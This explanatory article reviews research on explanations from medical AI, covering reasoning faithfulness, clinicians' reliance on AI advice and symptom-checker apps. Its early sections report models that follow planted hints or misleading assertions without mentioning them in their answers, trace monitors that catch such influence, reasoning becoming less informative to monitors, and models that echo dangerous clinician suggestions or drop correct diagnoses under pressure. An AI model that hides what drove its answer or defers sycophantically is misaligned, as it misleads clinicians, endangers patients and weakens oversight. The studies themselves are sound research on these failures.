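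In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic tested newer models that reason at length before answering. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Tests on medical questions give similar results. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to their 100 questions. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while GPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did. The researchers searched for mentions automatically and may have missed subtle ones.

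A bare instruction like this is rare in medicine, but it is not unusual for doctors to copy a wrong diagnosis from note to note in a patient's record. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 questions. One gave invented medical evidence for a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the option was correct. The assertion had more effect on all three models they tested. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% after the invented evidence. The assertion affected GPT-5.4 far less when the sentence presented it as the patient's view.

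On a subset of 1,153 questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad also checked whether the models mentioned the misleading sentence. The two models whose reasoning traces they could read mentioned it in 81–98% of the traces, but much less often in the answers meant for the user. In its visible answers, GPT-5.4 mentioned the invented evidence 48% of the time and the bare assertion only 13% of the time. In 61% of the answers that left out the assertion, GPT-5.4 had still chosen the asserted option. So even if an answer doesn't mention a misleading sentence, a doctor can't conclude that nothing in the record misled the model.

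The 81–98% range is consistent with Anthropic's lower figures, because a trace can mention a sentence without identifying it as an influence on the answer. Some critics also think hint tests understate how faithful models are, since an explanation can omit one influence and still describe the others correctly.

Another of Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiments suggests that written reasoning can affect the answer. They took 40 traces in which a small model chose the wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the original question without that sentence, and had the model finish. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model chose the wrong option, so the misleading sentence seems to have influenced the answer through the reasoning. But they did not compare these traces with ordinary ones, and a model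 tends to settle on an answer towards the end anyway.

Access to the trace also makes errors easier to catch. In the same study, a second language model looked for answers influenced by something other than the medical evidence. Given instructions on what to look for, it caught 78% of them when reading the best model's traces, but at most 32% when reading any model's visible answers, with false alarms on 5% of normal cases. The researchers had written the instructions after studying the same data, so these figures are probably too high. Traces also may not remain this useful. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that the model's written reasoning had become less informative to monitors.

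### When the doctor supplies the hint

A doctor can give a language model a hint without meaning to. If she types "cough, stuffy head, I think it's pneumonia" and the model replies "pneumonia", with reasons, she may take this for a second opinion when it is partly her own. If she then treated it as further evidence, she would partly be counting her own opinion twice.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models, some of them with several settings for how much reasoning to do, which made 21 versions in all. Each version got every case in three forms:

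- the case alone;
- the case with an expert's list of possible diagnoses, including the correct one, and sensible next steps;
- the case with a misleading list that left out the correct diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of them dangerous.

The researchers ran each form 20 times and told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor.

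The models nevertheless moved towards the expert's view. They named at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 66% of runs before seeing the expert's list and in 94% afterwards. They also listed the correct diagnosis more often after the expert's input, by 20 percentage points on average. Some of this gain must be copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. After the misleading input, they listed the correct diagnosis 5 points less often on average, but GPT-4o's rate fell by 30 points and Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell.

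Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Of the next steps that reviewers thought could cause death, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 runs, and GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%. A doctor would find this hard to notice because the model presents the suggestions as part of its own analysis.

Lopez and colleagues recommend that doctors who use easily swayed models get the model's list of diagnoses before entering their own. They didn't test whether this improves doctors' decisions. The advice still makes sense if the notes a doctor pastes in don't include anyone else's opinion, because her own opinion can't influence the list before she enters it. She should also save the list, because the model may change it once she disagrees.

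In another part of the study, the researchers argued with the models for a wrong diagnosis. When the argument was well made, GPT-4o gave up the correct diagnosis in 97% of runs, while GPT-5 with reasoning switched on did so in only 6–7%. But when GPT-5 was wrong, it accepted the correct diagnosis in only 26–28% of runs. A doctor therefore learns almost nothing from GPT-4o's agreement, and she may still be right when GPT-5 disagrees with her.

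One of the other remedies the researchers tested was a one-sentence statement that the doctor wasn't confident in her reasoning. Without it, the misleading input reduced the share of GPT-5's lists that included the correct diagnosis from 76% to 65%. Adding the statement eliminated that loss, and the model still benefited from the expert's input. However, GPT-5 continued to repeat many of the most dangerous suggestions.

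Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the suggested next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32% to 5%. It also discarded about a fifth of the helpful suggestions.

### Citations

A citation supports a written reason differently, because the user can check it without knowing how the model works. If the first reply linked "a stuffy nose makes pneumonia less likely" to van Vugt and colleagues' study, a doctor could open the study and find that it covers a related symptom, a runny nose, instead. The doctor could do this whether the model used the study to reach its diagnosis or found it afterwards.

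Language models often cite sources that don't support their claims. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. They used a program to split the answers into single statements and compare each with the sources the model had cited, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Even for GPT-4o with web search, which could look up pages before answering, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

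A statement may be correct even if the cited page doesn't support it, and newer models may do better than the ones in this study. But at rates like these, a link by itself is weak evidence, and a doctor should open the link for the statement her decision depends on.

An argument can be bad even if its citations are good. For example, one cited page may confirm that pneumonia causes coughing, and another that it can follow a cold. Both statements are true, but together they don't show that a particular patient has pneumonia.

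### A reason as an argument and as a record

A written reason can be a record of how the model reached its answer, or an argument that the answer is right. The tests with removed findings and planted hints show that it is an unreliable record. Even so, Barez and colleagues found that 14 of 35 papers on medical AI that used chain of thought relied on the written reasoning as an accurate record.

An argument can be sound even if it doesn't record how the model reached its answer, as with the sum of 36 and 59. The same is true of the reply that suggests a cold, because a doctor can confirm that the patient has a cough and a stuffy nose, that nasal symptoms count against pneumonia, and that a cold explains both symptoms better than pneumonia does. The reply that suggests pneumonia fails at the first step because the patient has no fever. Xu and colleagues similarly call reasoning "decorative"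 if it doesn't drive the answer, but accept that it may still help a reader check that answer.

Diagnosis is harder to check than addition because, as in the maze with three exits, sound reasons for one answer don't rule out a better one. The hint experiments show that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong option, so the fact that it argued for pneumonia is hardly evidence of pneumonia. A doctor can also ask the model to make the best case for a cold. Trials are needed to show whether doctors read written reasons this critically.

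Some questions about a diagnosis can only be answered with a record of how the model reached it. If the model suggested pneumonia because of an old diagnosis in the patient's notes, a sound argument based on the cough and fever won't reveal this, and the next patient with an outdated note may get a wrong diagnosis with reasons that look just as good. A hospital that wants to know how often this happens has to test the model, for example by adding a false diagnosis to a set of test records and counting how many of the model's answers change.

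## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A doctor can read an accurate explanation of how a program reached a diagnosis of pneumonia and still make the wrong decision. To find out whether explanations help, researchers give clinicians a series of cases, show some of the clinicians software with explanations, and count their correct diagnoses. The results conflict, partly because the experiments don't all compare the same things.

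### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Software can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject its verdict:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Software is right | Justified trust | Under-reliance |
| Software is wrong | Over-reliance | Justified distrust |

A doctor over-relies on a diagnostic program if she prescribes antibiotics for a cold because the screen displays "pneumonia", and under-relies on it if she dismisses that diagnosis when the patient's blood test was alarming.

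An explanation that only makes people more willing to accept verdicts will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, but average accuracy can still rise. Suppose a program says whether each of 100 coughing patients has pneumonia, and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who sees only the verdicts accepts 60 of the 80 right ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, she is also correct about the 12 patients whose wrong verdicts she rejects. She therefore gets 60 + 12 = 72 patients right.

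Now the program adds a persuasive paragraph to every verdict. The clinician accepts 76 of the correct verdicts and 14 of the wrong ones. She rejects the other 6 wrong verdicts, so she gets 76 + 6 = 82 patients right. Her accuracy has risen by 10 percentage points, but she now accepts 70% of the program's errors instead of 40%.

If the program is right for only half the patients a clinic uses it on, perhaps because of a bad prior, the same habits give about 68 correct diagnoses per 100 without the paragraph and 63 with it. In this example, the paragraph helps only when the program is right more than 60% of the time. A trial that reported only the rise from 72 to 82 would not show this.

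Real results can be similarly mixed, even without explanations. In *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT* (2026), clinicians reading head scans with AI caught 89.7% of critical abnormalities, up from 82.8%, but correctly cleared 78.9% of scans that had no critical abnormality, down from 84.5%.

### What a trial has to compare

A trial of explanations needs at least three conditions: no software, the software's conclusion alone, and the conclusion with an explanation. If no group sees the conclusion alone, the trial can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the conclusion. It also needs the condition without software, because the conclusion may have made clinicians' decisions worse and the explanation may only have reduced that harm.

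To measure over-reliance, researchers also have to include wrong verdicts on purpose, because a program that is right 95% of the time makes only one mistake in 20 cases, which is far too few. They can overdo this. A clinician who notices several absurd verdicts within an hour will start to distrust the rest, but in a clinic the same program might be right for weeks before it makes a serious mistake.

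A doctor who agrees with the program hasn't necessarily relied on it, because she might have diagnosed pneumonia anyway. To tell whether doctors relied on the program, researchers need to record their opinions before they see its conclusion, or compare them with a similar group working without it.

### Pneumonia, heart failure and biased software

Jabbour and colleagues used a design close to this one in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They recruited 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician got up to nine written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (lasting damage to the airways and lungs) was the cause.

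Two of the cases came without software. Six came with a program's estimates, three from a sound version and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased version gave a high probability of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap with each estimate. When the estimate was biased, the heatmap could mark something irrelevant to the disease, such as bone.

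Without software, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The estimates changed that as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sound estimate | +2.9 |
| Sound estimate and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased estimate | −11.3 |
| Biased estimate and heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps should have been most useful in the last row, because they could show that the program was using the wrong part of the image. They reduced the damage by only about 2 points, and the true effect could be zero (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Two thirds of the clinicians didn't know that AI programs could have systematic biases of this kind, so they may have had no reason to see a red patch over a bone as a warning.

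Without heatmaps, biased estimates did about four times as much harm as sound ones did good, so the program would stop being useful once about one patient in five triggered a bias. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about one in three, though that improvement may be due to chance.

The study is a strong argument against relying on heatmaps to protect patients from bad software, but its results apply less to other kinds of explanation. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test anything like the line "age over 80: raises pneumonia from 20% to 85%", which would have exposed the bias much more plainly than a patch of colour.

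### Melanoma and the same images twice

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a program that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The program lists the features it detected, in dermatologists' terms, and marks where they are. Dermatologists who saw these explanations were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the program more than when they saw only its conclusion, but they weren't significantly more accurate. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a concern because a confident doctor is less likely to order another test.

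In a later experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists each diagnose 16 images, first with the software's verdict alone and then with explanations as well. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. That is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

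The study's weak point is that the explained phase always came second and used the same images, so the dermatologists had already studied each lesion once. Some of the improvement may come from the second look. A third group that saw the images twice with no explanation either time would have shown whether it did.

The effect also varied a good deal between dermatologists: 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze more often when they disagreed with the program or the lesion was complex. So at least some of them were thinking through the disagreements instead of deferring to the program.

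Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues saw the same variation on a smaller scale in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The program's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations based on comparison with typical images reduced it to 14.3 days, but that difference could easily be chance. Some of the sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them, yet their confidence rose.

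### A box on the X-ray

*Care to Explain?* (2024), by Prinster and colleagues, compares two ways of explaining a program's advice about chest X-rays. In the study, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, saw the advice with either a box around the suspicious area or a comparison with example images from other patients. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the box were right 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw the comparison images. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively.

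The box seems the better choice, since it helped more when the advice was right than it hurt when the advice was wrong, and it was quicker to use. But the physicians were right in only a quarter of the cases with wrong advice, which is alarming. They all got advice and an explanation, so we don't know how they would have done alone. We can't tell from the study whether the wrong advice misled them or the X-rays were hard, or whether a box is better than no explanation.

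A trial with brain scans filled both gaps. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 participants look for bleeding inside the skull in 50 patients. Each participant saw every case in three separate sessions, in random order: without AI, with the AI's verdict, and with the verdict plus annotations on the scan. The random order prevented repeat viewings from favouring one condition, as they could have in the melanoma study.

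In a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, the annotations reduced under-reliance and improved accuracy and confidence, particularly for difficult scans that did show bleeding. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, that the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases, and that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 compared with no AI. For a reader who reads 80% of scans correctly unaided, that would mean 88%.

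This figure covers only the cases where the AI was right. It also compares annotated advice with no advice at all, so it includes the benefit of the verdict as well as any benefit of the annotations.

The finding in the preprint's title also needs care, since under-reliance can do more total harm simply because the program is usually right. The advice was correct on 40 of the 50 scans (80%), so readers had only 10 chances to accept wrong advice. A reader who rejected 15% of the correct advice and accepted half of the wrong advice would make six errors from under-reliance and five from over-reliance, even though she was much worse at spotting bad advice than at recognising good advice. The total harm is still what matters to a hospital, as long as its own program is right about as often.

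*Calibrating Reliance* reports similar findings. More than 300 medical professionals gave their own opinion on material such as knee scans, spinal X-rays and heart tracings, then saw the AI's advice. Their accuracy rose by only 2 points, and rejecting good advice was more common and more damaging than accepting bad advice.

### Reasons written by a language model

Radiologists can check a box drawn on a scan by looking inside it, but written reasons are harder to check against the image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three formats of GPT-4 output on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions with CT or MRI scans. One group worked without GPT-4, and the others got its output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked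 list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasons were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked without help and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. Compared with working without help, seeing only the diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 points and seeing the list raised it by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

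Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians notice when the model is wrong. Their own figures on how often radiologists followed the model don't really support that:

| Format | Model's first choice was right | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 90% | 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 88% | 80% |
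| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91% | 30% |

Radiologists were much less likely to follow errors when they saw step-by-step reasons than when they saw the list, but the reasons made no difference compared with the diagnosis alone. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained mistakes, radiologists followed it 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. If they had been checking the steps, one would expect them to follow it less often.

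Some of the advantage probably came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in one more case out of 20 when asked to reason step by step. That could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right, the step-by-step group still did better. But on the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the format made no significant difference, and the radiologists given the list were right slightly more often than those given the step-by-step reasons (96% against 94%). The step-by-step group's lead over the group given only a diagnosis also became uncertain (P = 0.081) when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills.

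The result for the list is a problem for anyone who wants software to show a differential diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five diseases makes the list seem complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth. That is plausible, but the list in this study was also a poor differential. It gave reasons for each disease but none against it, and a doctor can't choose between pneumonia and a cold when each comes with only a short paragraph of good reasons in its favor.

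Wrong advice from a language model can worsen physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. Half of the physicians got correct advice on every case, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half the cases contained errors, the difference on those cases must have been about twice as large, unless the errors also affected how the physicians handled the other three.

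These physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, so training alone evidently doesn't solve the problem. But the study had no group without advice, so its results don't show whether a physician who missed the diagnosis did so because of ChatGPT's advice or would have missed it anyway.

In an earlier experiment on treatment, a simple explanation seems to have made bad advice more harmful. Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, had 220 clinicians choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The program's recommendations didn't make the clinicians more accurate overall. When a wrong recommendation came with a little easily read information about the patient's features, they were significantly less accurate than when they chose alone. A short list of true facts about a patient can make a conclusion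 seem supported when it doesn't follow from them, as "based on cough and stuffy head" does for a diagnosis of pneumonia.

### Experts, novices and the difficulty of measuring resistance

People who know less about a task have more to gain from advice but are less able to tell when it is bad. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which the researchers thought that emergency and internal medicine doctors, who are less expert than radiologists at reading X-rays, might benefit most from diagnostic software. The less experienced readers in the brain-scan trial also found the annotations especially useful.

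It is less clear whether expertise protects doctors from wrong advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions and asked for their three most likely diagnoses. The program was right about 79% of the time. Physicians saw its conclusion with either a confidence figure alone or one of three explanations: a heatmap, similar images, or text written by a language model.

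Without the program, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and the program raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The plain verdict with a confidence figure helped most (about 26 points) and the language model's explanation helped least (about 18), though the difference could be due to chance. When the program was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient and attribute this to their expertise.

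A simpler explanation is that doctors who are right about only one case in nine have almost no accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the program's wrong diagnosis gets the same score, even though the program has misled her. To measure resistance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the program's wrong answer.

The study's measure of deference has the same problem. It classifies physicians as "deferential" if they were wrong on every case where the program was wrong, and each physician saw two or three such cases. Someone who ignored the program and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 70–80% chance of missing them all and being labeled deferential. As one would expect, "deferential" physicians also did worse before they saw any advice.

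Xu and colleagues found that medical students relied on the program more than physicians did on the same photographs, whether the program was right or wrong, which is better evidence that experience matters. They also found one clear benefit of the written explanations. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the explanations than without any AI, even when the program was wrong. A doctor who knows she is unsure can send the patient to a specialist, which in practice may help the patient more than a better guess.

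### Checking takes time

Some of these results fit Fok and Weld's criterion that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets people check the answer. An annotation on a brain scan marks a spot where a trained reader can look for blood, but a heatmap over the lungs doesn't show what the program saw there. The step-by-step reasons for a CT scan are somewhere between the two in how easily they can be checked, since a radiologist can look for each feature they mention.

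But clinicians also have to check the explanations. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted areas away from the disease. In the other study, the explanation was a box on an X-ray, which is about as easy to check as an explanation can be. Clinicians in both studies still did very poorly when the advice was wrong.

Checking takes time, and makers often sell such software as a way to save time. In the brain-scan trial, correct annotated advice made readers only about 2 seconds faster per scan than no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. A much larger saving might have suggested that they had stopped checking. Prinster and colleagues found that physicians accepted advice more quickly when it came with a box, which improves efficiency when the box is in the right place.

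Experiments rarely reproduce the pressure of a clinic. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study could take as long as they liked. Rosbach and colleagues did vary the time available in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but the experts seemed to move further towards the wrong figure when hurried.

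### Committing to a diagnosis first

The simplest remedy for over-reliance is to make the doctor write down her own diagnosis before the program displays anything. A general practitioner who has written "probably a cold" will at least notice the conflict when the program displays "pneumonia", and she will have to decide which diagnosis is wrong.

Outside medicine this has worked to some extent. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with advice from a program that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. All three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and its explanation immediately. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which could make those designs harder to sell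 to hospitals.

With medical images, giving an opinion before seeing the AI's seems to make people more stubborn but no better at judging when the AI is right. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of animals. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's view. This reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, which is undesirable if the program is usually right. In *Calibrating Reliance*, where everybody gave an opinion first, under-reliance was the main problem.

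Xu and colleagues tested the effect of order directly by randomly assigning physicians to see the program's diagnosis before or after making their own. Final accuracy was about the same (a difference of 2 points, confidence interval −5 to 9). More physicians were labelled "deferential" when the advice came first, by 19 points among those with written explanations, but that label is doubtful. In the preprint, they state that showing AI suggestions first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. In the abstract of the 2026 version in *Nature Medicine*, which Stanford University reproduces, they claim only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The weaker wording fits the results better, and neither version gives much support to their recommendation in the preprint that clinicians always decide first.

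Some evidence even favors the opposite order, with suggestions coming before the doctor forms an opinion. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2015), Kostopoulou and colleagues had 297 British general practitioners diagnose simulated patients. Those who got a list of diseases to consider before asking any questions were right 69% of the time, compared with 63% without a list. A list that arrived after the doctor had formed an opinion hardly helped (64%). By then she had already chosen her questions and hadn't asked about the disease she was missing.

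These results are easier to reconcile than they look. The early list named possibilities without picking one, so clinicians had no verdict to accept. It widened the search at a stage when considering more diseases took little effort, whereas a verdict of "pneumonia" would narrow it. For our patient with the cough, a sensible order would be to start with a list of diseases to rule out, take the history and examine the chest, write down a diagnosis, and only then look at the program's verdict. If the program is an easily swayed chatbot, the clinician should also keep that diagnosis from it until it has answered, as Lopez and colleagues advise. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

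### Evidence for and against several diagnoses

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the Australian computer scientist Tim Miller argues that the problem starts when a program recommends an answer and then defends it, because the user can only accept or reject the recommendation. People often do so without engaging with the explanation. Miller describes two advisers, Bluster, who says what to do and why, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives the evidence for and against it.

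Miller calls the second approach *evaluative AI*. The user proposes hypotheses and the program supplies the evidence on each one, including the evidence against the user's favourite. It need not recommend anything. For the cough and the stuffy head, a doctor who asked about two diseases might see this:

- Pneumonia. For: nothing specific, since every patient in the comparison group has a cough. Against: stuffy nose.
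- Cold. For: stuffy nose. Against: nothing entered so far.
- Would help to tell them apart: temperature, chest examination, C-reactive protein.

A program can produce such a display from the same likelihood ratios as the balance sheet for pneumonia. One advantage is that the display doesn't depend on a prior. The general practitioner supplies her own estimate of how common pneumonia is among her patients, so a figure of 43% from an emergency department can't determine the result without her noticing. But her estimate may be bad, and a program with a well-chosen prior would then be more accurate than she is.

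Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), using weights of evidence. Participants judged the price range of houses. Those shown evidence for and against each range were more accurate, and relied less on the program when it was wrong, than those given a recommendation with an explanation, but they also rejected slightly more good advice. This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, because accuracy rose while over-reliance fell, which a merely persuasive explanation can't achieve. But a layperson pricing a house is doing a very different task from a doctor assessing a sick patient at the end of a clinic, since house prices can be looked up and most people have some idea what makes a house expensive.

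Under the proposal, a doctor who never thinks of pneumonia would never ask for the evidence on it. This would happen in practice, because primary care physicians already miss a large share of pneumonias. The program could suggest the hypotheses itself, as the early lists for general practitioners did, but it would have to avoid the problem with the ranked list of five, where radiologists followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time. Leaving the list unranked and giving the evidence against every entry might be enough, and a trial could test this by adding one group to Spitzer and colleagues' design.

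Miller's approach also requires the most from users where the software is strongest. Withholding the verdict of a program that is right far more often than the doctor leads to fewer correct diagnoses, as Emanuel and his co-authors would presumably object. A clinic could compromise by having the doctor work through the evidence before seeing the program's verdict, then get a second opinion from a colleague if her conclusion differs from the program's. That would take longer, and it would not change the diagnosis in easy cases, which are the majority.

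## Explanations for patients

Someone who enters a cough and a stuffy nose into an app at home knows much less than a doctor would. Nobody has listened to his chest, and he may not own a thermometer. He probably doesn't know that a stuffy nose counts against pneumonia, so "your congestion is consistent with pneumonia" will look as convincing to him as a true reason. He also has to decide whether to see a doctor, and how soon, rather than choose between an X-ray and antibiotics.

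Patients know their own symptoms better than anyone else. If the screen lists a temperature of 39.6 °C, they can see if they mistyped it, and they can tell whether "congestion" means the nose or the chest.

Many people now use AI to learn about their health without consulting a doctor. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* (2026) cites surveys by KFF, a health policy organisation. In one, 29% of patients used AI to find health information, up from 17% two years earlier. In another, 42% of those who used AI to learn about their health didn't follow up with a professional, though some of them presumably had minor illnesses and didn't need to.

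### What the apps display

In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2021), Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues surveyed ten commercial symptom checkers, all of them chatbots. The chatbots typically explained a result in a single sentence, which either named the one or two symptoms that counted most or gave the number of people with the same symptoms who got the same diagnosis. Users couldn't choose which kind of explanation they got.

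For their own experiment, the researchers wrote a sentence of the second kind: "8,217 people with your symptoms were diagnosed with a Migraine." The number sounds impressive, but the sentence omits the total number of people with those symptoms. If 8,217 people with a cough and a stuffy head had pneumonia, they would be half of 16,434 people with those symptoms but only 3.6% of 228,000. The researchers chose a large number because people in pilot interviews took smaller ones as a sign of less advanced AI.

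Chatbots that run on language models give longer explanations, and patients can ask follow-up questions such as "Why not a cold?" But the explanations may cite symptoms the patient never mentioned, such as a fever.

Woodcock and colleagues also point out that the app's explanations are meant to win enough trust that people follow its advice and don't burden the health system, while users want to know what is wrong with them.

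### The Cedars-Sinai notice

Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, offers patients an online health chat that runs on software from the company K Health. The chat asks about 25 questions in five minutes and then lists possible conditions. Cedars-Sinai's *Tool Mechanism & Limitations* explains where the list comes from in far more detail than one sentence could, and a user can act on some of that detail.

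The models first learned from the records of two million patients of an Israeli health insurer, and later from interviews on the platform and the expertise of its doctors. A hospital could compare those patients with its own, but a patient can do little with this information. A line such as "4 in 100 people with your answers had pneumonia" would tell them more. The list also shows the diagnoses doctors gave to similar people, which weren't always correct.

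**Missing information.** Cedars-Sinai acknowledges that the models have less information than a clinician, who can look up earlier visits. They also use no outside data, which it says makes current trends hard to capture. Telling users this is useful because they may have information that the program lacks. A user who knows that half his office has COVID-19, for example, can take a test.

The software considers 220 common conditions and can't suggest anything else. The notice lists them, so a user can look up the disease he is worried about. The list includes pneumonia, influenza, COVID-19 and upper respiratory infection (which includes the common cold), but not bronchitis, whooping cough or lung cancer, which also cause coughing. (The printed list has slightly over 200 entries, so a few may be missing.) Hardly anyone with a cough will read 200 names, so the app could tell users which common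 causes of a cough it doesn't consider.

The app hides conditions with a probability of about 5% or less, "depending on the condition". On the earlier figures, our user has a 3.6% probability of pneumonia, so a 5% cut-off would hide it from him. If he added a fever, the probability would rise to about 10% and pneumonia would appear. Hiding unlikely conditions is a reasonable way to avoid frightening people who have colds. But a user who doesn't see pneumonia on the list may well think that the app has ruled it out, when the chance could be 1 in 25. Most people would want to know about a 1 in 25 chance of a blood clot in the lung. The app may use a lower cut-off for dangerous diseases, but the notice gives no figures.

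The app also leaves out conditions that somebody has classed as non-serious, and the notice doesn't name them. If a cold is one of them, a user with a cough, a stuffy nose and a fever could see pneumonia on the list but not the cold that more probably explains his symptoms. Even if the program used the right temperature and a sensible prior and calculated everything correctly, the user would still get the verdict of pneumonia from the start of this example. The app should at least display "a minor illness is more likely" when it has calculated that.

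The notice cites two studies but states that nobody has run a prospective clinical trial, which would follow patients from the time they use the software. It also states that the list isn't a diagnosis, which matters for how the law treats the software, and advises the user to talk to a clinician on the platform.

K Health's software also makes suggestions to those clinicians. It withholds them when its confidence is low, according to *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025), an *Annals of Internal Medicine* study of remote visits. The Cedars-Sinai notice describes no such safeguard for the patient's own list, though patients are less able than doctors to spot an unreliable result.

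### What people trust and like

Most studies of explanations for patients have measured how people feel about them. Penn State's *Explanations in online symptom checkers could improve user trust* (2021) describes research by Chun-Hua Tsai and colleagues, who first interviewed users of symptom checkers. Many did not understand why the apps asked certain questions or which answers had led to the result. One complained that the app "doesn't tell me why my symptoms have a match" and only gave statistics.

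For *Exploring and Promoting Diagnostic Transparency and Explainability in Online Symptom Checkers*, Tsai and colleagues conducted interviews and then built a COVID-19 symptom checker with three kinds of explanation: a reason after each question, a summary based on the user's answers, and an example of a patient with identical answers who got the same advice. Users had a better experience with the explanations and more confidence in the result. The researchers also claim that explanations help people make informed decisions, but confidence in a recommendation isn't evidence of that. The study was also small, with 25 people in the interviews and 20 in the test.

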